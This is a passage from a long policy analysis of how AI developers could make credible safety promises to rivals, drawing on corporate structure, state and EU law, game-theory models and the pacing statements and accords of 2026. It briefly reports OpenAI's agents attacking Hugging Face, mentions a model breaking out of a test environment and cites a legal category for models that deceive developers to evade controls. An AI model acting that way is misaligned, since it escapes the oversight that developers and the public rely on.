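If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has written into its structure something like the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. The founders and staff would have to use a legal procedure instead of threatening to resign, and they might use it well, for example against trustees who cared too little about safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the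 Federal Reserve and a physicist.

Still, the people who could overrule the trustees have far more money at stake than the trustees do. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which weakens the financial temptation much as OpenAI's profit cap did, but leaves each of them about $4 billion.

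Investors and suppliers can also put pressure on a company without holding votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30. At the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz cites, a year's revenue would be $67.2 billion, less than the amount due. In Williamson's terms, Anthropic has given its most valuable hostages to its suppliers, and it would lose them by slowing down, not by rushing. Some suppliers have more than one source of leverage. Broadcom provides equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, although Zinner stresses that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

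The share sale also made a pause more affordable. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, more than enough to pay that year's commitments even with no revenue. It is unclear whether its leaders would spend the money that way. In October, Kahn (2026) predicted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the listing would put growing pressure on the company's unusual structure.

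### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's history shows how little founders can bind an owner after selling their company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed who was on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more independence, including the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind depended on its parent company for money, and in 2019 Google's holding company forgave about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with another research team, Google Brain.

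Musk registered xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. A year after the change, one of his lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing. If Musk's own lawyer could miss the change, a rival could easily have kept relying on a commitment that no longer existed. xAI's status failed the second test completely, because the people it was supposed to restrain could drop it without telling anyone.

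### Can these structures make a promise believable?

The first argument for these structures is that they can outlast a company's leaders. A rival may trust Dario Amodei or Zico Kolter but know nothing about their successors. A structure can also protect leaders who want to keep a costly promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders would have required them to accept it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the public interest and refuse.

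This protection matters most when someone wants to buy the company. American courts give directors wide freedom over ordinary business decisions, so a conventional company can usually delay a product for safety without losing a lawsuit. Neither a conventional company nor a public benefit corporation can blame the law if it rushes its tests.

The duty to consider the public is also weak. Under Delaware law, directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and make a choice that someone of sound judgment could agree with. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not the people whom the company might harm. In a private company, those suing must own at least 2% of the stock, while in a listed company $2 million worth is enough.

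Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much cheaper to bring. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion, whereas about 24,100 shares at the offer price now meet the requirement. A safety group or a competitor could afford that. Winning would be far harder, because Anthropic could offer plausible reasons for almost any release. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The few other listed benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, offer little guidance, since none faces decisions as large as those in an AI race.

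### What a rival could infer

A rival can estimate how much a structure adds by working out how likely it is to stop a rushed release. Suppose company A thinks there is a 60% chance that company B's leaders will be careful anyway. If they decide to rush, B's directors can prevent the release only if they find out in time, vote to stop it and enforce their decision. With a 50% chance of success at each step, they would prevent one rushed release in eight. A's confidence that B won't rush a release would rise from 60% to 65%, still below the 71% it needs in the earlier stag hunt. Reaching 71% would require about a two-in-three chance at each step.

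OpenAI is weakest at the last step. Its safety committee has strong powers and a growing supply of outside information, but staff and investors reversed the board's decision the only time it openly defied the company's leaders. A rival could reasonably expect the committee to ask for a short delay or an extra safeguard, but should be less sure that it could impose a long halt. For Anthropic, the middle step is the most doubtful. Investors cannot easily remove the trust's directors, but nobody knows whether those directors would vote against founders whom they know and respect, and who may be able to overrule the trust with the staff's help. A rival should place almost no extra trust in Google or SpaceX because of their corporate structure, and should judge them by their conduct and the laws that apply to them.

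These structures bind a company to benefit humanity as its own directors understand that benefit, so even a board that never gave in to pressure might not act as a competitor hoped. Directors who believe the world is safer if their company builds AGI first could conclude that the mission requires them to race. Stronger protection for the directors would also make it harder for a rival to change their minds.

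A hostage can reassure rivals only if the company would lose it by breaking a promise they care about. Anthropic's 5% stock contribution to its Public Benefit Fund is a gift rather than a hostage, because the company would not lose it by breaking a safety promise. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each placed stock worth $50 billion with an independent holder. If either company used a new model before completing an agreed set of tests, the holder would give that company's stake to charities chosen by the other. Neither company would profit from the other's failure, so each would be less tempted to make false accusations. They would still need someone to decide whether a breach had occurred and a court willing to enforce the decision.

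## Public accountability and legal enforcement

A company that makes a public promise puts its reputation at risk, even if no court ever rules against it. That risk deters the company from breaking its promise only if the promise is clear enough for people to recognize a breach, someone is watching, and those who notice a breach can punish the company.

### The cost of being seen to break a promise

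In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 2 by rushing while its rival is careful. Suppose it would lose 10 in sales and staff if people recognized that it had broken its word. The promise should then hold as long as the chance of recognition is above 20%. If the company gained 90 by rushing, a loss of 10 would not deter it even if exposure were certain. For OpenAI's pledge of computing power, the chance of recognition may have been below 20%, because the company never published the schedule that would have revealed a breach.

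Customers, staff, investors and voters can punish a company that breaks its promises, but none of them does it reliably. Customers can easily switch between models of similar quality, but most choose on price and performance and never read a safety report. Staff know more, but they may lose their shares if they resign. Investors may welcome a broken promise, since a company that cuts its tests short can sell its model sooner. Voters can elect politicians who want stricter laws, but those laws also burden the companies that kept their promises.

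The public may also blame a whole industry for what one company did. Suppose five similar companies each lose 1 unit because of a scandal. If the company that caused it gained 2 units by rushing, it still comes out 1 unit ahead, while its four careful rivals lose 4 units in total.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear inspectors

American chemical companies shared a poor reputation in the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade, and that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices, but each company set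 its own targets and graded its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks have much the same design, since each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has respected them.

King and Lenox could test the program because federal law made plants report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type, and measured how quickly each company improved.

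Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the program did harm is weak. But King and Lenox found no sign that it made its members cleaner.

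King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's private regulator. INPO sends inspectors into plants and is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its findings, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

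A scheme like INPO should be easier to run in AI because there are only a few leading developers, just as nuclear power had few operators. But government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival. AI developers would therefore need a stronger threat behind their inspectors than the nuclear industry did.

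By 2002, Responsible Care had added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

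### Making a company's own rules binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety frameworks the legal backing that the White House's voluntary accord lacks. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The company sets the thresholds and writes the other rules itself, and the state can penalize it for breaking them.

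New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to fulfill them. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act.

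| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of the most advanced models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main documents | Published framework, and a public report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California | Framework and model report for the European AI Office |
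| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can have models evaluated |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No section on this | Protection for safety staff | Confidential reporting channel |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
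| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

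### Old disputes under the new laws

These laws would have settled some arguments over voluntary promises. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published its safety report 22 days later. A developer must now publish the report no later than the day it deploys the model. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough for the law to cover it, Google would have struggled to use that exception, because it opened the model to users of its free app within a week of release.

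The laws also let someone other than the company interpret its framework. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards, and outsiders could only debate whether its partial pause on Astra was enough. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, California's attorney general could ask a court to decide. Competitors cannot bring such a case.

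The time allowed for disclosing revisions leaves a much bigger gap. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. It could apparently loosen a limit without telling its rivals for a month, and some recent leads have been shorter than that.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers the following:

- Theft of or tampering with model weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result
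- Loss of control of a model, with the same result
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage
- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

OpenAI's agents do not appear to have injured anyone when they attacked Hugging Face, so SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack unless the agents had deceived the company.

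Rivals would not see the reports in any case, because California, New York and Illinois exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals. The same applies to the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must normally send to state officials every three months. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and encourages candor. A rival can still benefit if it trusts the officials to act on what they read.

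### Who can speak up, and who audits

The special whistleblower protections in California and Illinois apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified, although California's general whistleblower law could have covered him. The special protections also apply only to disclosures to the authorities, to superiors, or to colleagues with the power to investigate, and not to disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with its outside evaluator, the special protection in California's SB 53 would probably not have helped him.

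Qualifying disclosures are strongly protected. Once an employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. The European AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

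Illinois goes further than the other states on audits. Under the state's AI safety act, an outside auditor must report every year on whether a developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Under that rule, Anthropic could not hire Goodfire, in which it has invested, as its auditor. But a developer would still choose and pay its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat normally did.

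### How much a violation costs

The RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest level at which the fine applies. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue.

Later violations cost up to $3 million each, so the total depends on how courts count them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not specify whether a failure that lasts a year is one violation or 365. If a court counted each day separately, the maximum penalty for the year would be about $1.1 billion, or 2.2% of that company's revenue.

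New York first passed a tougher version of its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original fines were ten times as high. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as killing or seriously injuring 100 people. The amended act has no such ban. None of the three state laws directly lets officials block a dangerous model, a power Amodei wants the federal government to have.

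The European Union can fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost far more. But *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes private talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with these powers reserved for cases in which talks are not enough.

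A small fine can be worse than none. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes day-care centers in Haifa that began fining parents for picking up their children late. About twice as many parents came late, and the number stayed high after the fines ended, probably because parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. An AI company might likewise treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a test. This seems less likely if the attorney general has to sue to collect the fine, because the embarrassment of a public lawsuit over a broken safety rule would hurt the company far more than the fine itself.

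### Liability for harm and for misleading statements

The state laws leave ordinary liability in place, so victims of an AI disaster could still sue. They would generally have to show that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. Causation could be hard to prove if a criminal combined a model's advice with information from elsewhere. A developer's published framework could help victims, because American courts often accept a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof.

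The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful. Suppose another month of tests would cost $200 million. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the company would have to pay all of it, the tests are worth their cost to the company if they cut the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points. If the company could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the tests would have to cut the risk by a full percentage point. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyzes how companies have less reason to be careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than the catastrophes that most worry AI developers.

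SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. An exception protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was not yet doubling its rate of research shows how hard a violation could be to prove. METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate but thought the wording could have been more informative. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the statement was misleading, that it was about catastrophic risk, and that it was important enough to be material.

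If a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it over important misstatements in its filings. That may be one reason Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met its research threshold. But the same law can encourage vagueness, because courts usually dismiss claims based on general boasts. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying "we take safety seriously" than by making a precise promise.

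### A legal floor and the need for trust

If the law made every developer careful, rivals would have assurance instead of trust, and would learn little about one another's intentions. A racing company would also publish a framework if California required it, so complying doesn't distinguish a company from one that is racing. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found a similar effect in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). People who had cooperated under a binding contract attributed their cooperation to the contract, and trusted each other less once it was gone.

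This matters because the state laws may not last. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the White House has tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. If the state laws were overridden, years of compliance might have earned developers little trust.

But a company deciding whether to be careful needs enough confidence in its rivals, whatever the source, and the law can reduce how much it needs. In the earlier stag hunt, a fine of f for carelessness changes the trust threshold to

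p* = (10 − f) / 14

Suppose each point is worth $1 billion. The threshold starts at 0.71, and a $1 million fine doesn't visibly change it. The maximum European fine, $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, would lower it to 0.61, or to 0.66 if the company saw only a 50% chance of paying. A legal minimum can also limit how far ahead a careless rival gets, which lowers the threshold even without a fine.

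The two kinds of confidence can also work together. If the law guarantees basic tests, rivals need to trust each other only about further precautions. A developer can still show good intentions by doing more than the law requires.

### The risk that companies promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write easier ones. A developer that promises twelve tests and completes eleven can be fined for breaking the law, while a competitor that promises eight and completes all eight cannot, even though it was less careful.

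It is hard to tell how often this happens. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, and a $1 million fine is too small to explain such a large change. Meta's refusal to sign the European code is a clearer example. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Meta cited "legal uncertainties" and objected that the code went far beyond the AI Act. A company can reasonably refuse new duties that it thinks lawmakers never approved, but Meta had accepted the White House and Seoul commitments, which courts would not normally enforce.

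Lawmakers can limit the problem by setting minimum standards for what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The European code goes further by requiring signatories to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. As the best companies improve their methods, others would have to improve theirs too. The state-of-the-art requirement would also make it harder for all the companies to weaken their promises together. However, the EU's AI Office would have to decide what counts as the state of the art in a field where the companies know the most. New York's new AI office can write further disclosure rules, so it could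 require every developer to answer the same detailed questions about its tests.

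## Promises that companies make together

A company has little reason to write strict rules for itself if its rivals can write looser ones. It risks less if its promise depends on what its rivals do, or if all the companies accept the same rule at once.

### Unilateral, conditional and joint promises

A unilateral promise applies no matter what a company's rivals do. Anthropic made one in 2023, when it promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. A conditional promise applies only if others act too. In a joint agreement, several companies accept the same terms at the same time.

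Anthropic came close to making a conditional promise in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

A condition of this kind makes caution cheaper. In the earlier stag hunt, a company that is careful alone gets −10, so it needs to be 71% confident in its rival. Suppose instead that it will be careful only if it can see that its rival is careful too. If the rival rushes, the company also rushes and gets 0, so it can afford to make the offer however little it trusts the rival. This works only if the company can check reliably. If its checks miss a careless rival with probability m, the trust threshold is

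p* = 10m / (4 + 10m)

The threshold is 0.33 if the checks miss one careless rival in five, and 0.56 if they miss half.

Two companies that make conditional promises can end up waiting for each other to go first. A joint agreement avoids this by setting a common starting date. It can also include penalties, which companies would need in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's essay adds that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

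### A model of agreements that companies may refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled a race in which signing a safety agreement is optional. Two teams race to complete a series of development steps and win a large prize. A safe team pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability r a disaster destroys its winnings. The teams belong to a population of 100, in which less successful teams tend to copy more successful ones.

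Without agreements or penalties, there are three possibilities:

- If r is below 1 − 1/s, taking risks pays best for the teams as a group, and most teams take them.
- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), the group would do better if every team were safe, but most teams take risks anyway.
- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), safety is best for the group and most teams choose it.

The first limit comes from comparing a pair of unsafe teams with a pair of safe ones. The unsafe teams finish s times as fast but have a probability r of losing the prize, so they do better than the safe teams if s × (1 − r) is more than 1. Teams keep taking risks above this limit, up to the second one, because an unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits on r are 33% and 78%.

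Han and colleagues then let the teams agree to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both teams sign it. If one signs and then cheats, its partner can slow it down, but loses some speed by doing so. A team that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment. Some signers act safely with other signers, punish cheaters, and take risks against teams that refuse to sign.

This last strategy works in much of the middle range, where safety is needed but does not arise by itself. A team gains little by refusing to sign, because its rival will not be careful alone. In the low-risk range, most teams openly refuse to sign and take risks, which is best for the group in this model. If teams could instead punish all risk-taking, with no option to stay outside an agreement, they would suppress useful risks when punishing required little sacrifice and allow too many dangerous ones when it required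 a lot.

The agreement works less well when punishing a cheater slows the punisher too much. In the favorable case, punishment cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7. In the unfavorable case, the punisher's speed falls to 0, and teams that sign and then cheat begin to appear. An outside institution can punish cheaters instead, with similar results, though a smaller penalty prevents less unsafe development.

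The model is too optimistic about AI in at least two ways. First, it assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, which is why a 30% chance of one can be acceptable. If a disaster harmed everyone, safety would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. Second, the model has a population of 100, in which signers can prosper by dealing with one another, but among four or five leading AI developers, a single refusal could lead the rest to start racing again.

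### The July statement and the September endorsements

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for government help with coordination. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not yet call for a slowdown. The statement has since gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

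John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Common knowledge can help well-intentioned companies trust one another.

On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his plan for pacing the next morning. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details "need working through".

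None of these endorsements specified a rate of progress or a date. Amodei and Altman made only one definite promise for their own companies, to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that limiting the rate of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it with government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

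On September 23 Altman went further and told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this was a unilateral promise about speed, the kind rivals would most like to hear and OpenAI would find hardest to keep.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company is to have the following:

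- Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator
- An independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start".

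The four layers do not limit speed. A company could adopt all four and still double its rate of progress, as long as its controls kept up.

Under the accord's most demanding clause, the controls should ensure models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. If another model broke out of a test environment, critics could accuse the company of breaching the accord, but the company could answer that it had promised controls, not perfect results. The accord assigns oversight to a committee of the company's own board.

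The government can punish a company. It used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and according to a headline in The Information, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, vowed to use such controls if AI companies do not cooperate with the government. But a penalty at an official's discretion is a poor substitute for the one in Han and colleagues' model, because officials might impose it over a political quarrel or fail to impose it after a real breach.

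### Proposals in October and November

In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race might end. The Information first reported the meeting, and Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) ("Sam Altman Privately Discusses Three Paths for Governing Superintelligence and Says OpenAI Cannot Give Up Its Competitive Edge") gives a fuller account in Chinese. Under the plan he preferred, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect developers whose models reached a certain level of capability. Alternatively, the main developers might merge, or one company might get so far ahead that it could stop all the others, an outcome Altman opposed.

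He also told the staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for everyone to agree. That is hard to reconcile with a unilateral promise to slow down. His statement to the Security Council makes more sense as a conditional promise whose condition the other companies have not yet met.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body around the end of the year. They disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. On October 19, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, to draw up a policy framework on the speed of AI research. This is one of the few goals about the pace of AI research that have a date, but it is not a firm commitment.

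Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of the frontier. He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time.

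Amodei also wrote in that essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The company's June essay had been more open to a temporary pause. Amodei may have meant only that a general halt is unrealistic, but a rival that had hoped to accept the June offer would now have reason to ask whether that offer still stood.

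### The December deadlines and the cryptography statement

On December 3 the White House published dates for putting the accord into practice. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the auditor reported nothing for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators before the White House set these dates, so the promise may require little new from them.

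That month, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures are the closest the two rivals have come to joint restraint, but they cover how the companies handle dangerous results, not the pace of research.

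The table shows how little of the year's activity bound any company to slow down.

| Statement | Who made a promise | What they promised | By when | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | No company | Nothing | No date | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan, September 12 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Immediately for Anthropic | Refusing that access |
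| Endorsements of pacing, September 12 | No company | Nothing definite | No date | Nothing definite |
| Altman at the UN, September 23 | OpenAI | To slow down | No known date | Failing to slow down, if anyone could measure it |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | No dates until December | Leaving out a layer |
| Altman's proposals, October | No company | Nothing | No date | Nothing |
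| Anthropic's roadmap, October 19 | Anthropic, as a goal | A policy framework on the speed of research | January 15, 2027 | Having no framework by then |
| Amodei's five principles, November | No company, unless Congress acts | Nothing definite | No date | Nothing definite |
| Accord deadlines, December 3 | The same six companies | An internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Missing any of them |
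| Accord deadlines, December 3 | The same six companies | Minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Having no standards by then |
| Cryptography statement, December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Restricted access to findings, and new safeguards | Access already restricted | Wider access, which outsiders might never notice |

### Whether anyone has slowed down

There is no public evidence that any leading developer has progressed more slowly since September 12. OpenAI's clearest slowdown was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models, but this followed the Hugging Face attack and ended before the leaders endorsed pacing. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI roughly matched it within about a week. METR also estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, although most of the period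 the estimate covers came before the September statements.

The companies might have gone even faster without their new evaluators and safeguards, but nobody can test this because no company said how fast it would otherwise have gone. A numerical promise would have been easier to check. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, so OpenAI could have promised to keep the annual drop below 0.078 and let METR verify the measurements. It might have made up for slower progress in pretraining during later stages of training, but rivals would at least have had something to measure.

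### Antitrust law

If several companies promised one another to slow down, they might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

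Safety might not be a good defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

A company that slows down by itself faces little legal risk, because the law requires proof of an agreement. Felstead applies this to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer would pause when its model failed a safety test, and other developers would pause similar work. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, intermediate if each has a separate contract with the same auditor, and high if they sign a contract with one another. The terms that would persuade rivals to trust a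 pause, such as verification and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

Even a public conditional promise carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only major rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had said on a public earnings call that the company would stop undercutting the rival if the rival did the same. An AI company that offered to slow down if others did would have a much better motive, but its offer would take a similar form.

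OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival has the same problem. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI also promised to assist the rival. The rival would presumably have to consent to this help, which could turn a lawful unilateral decision into an unlawful agreement.

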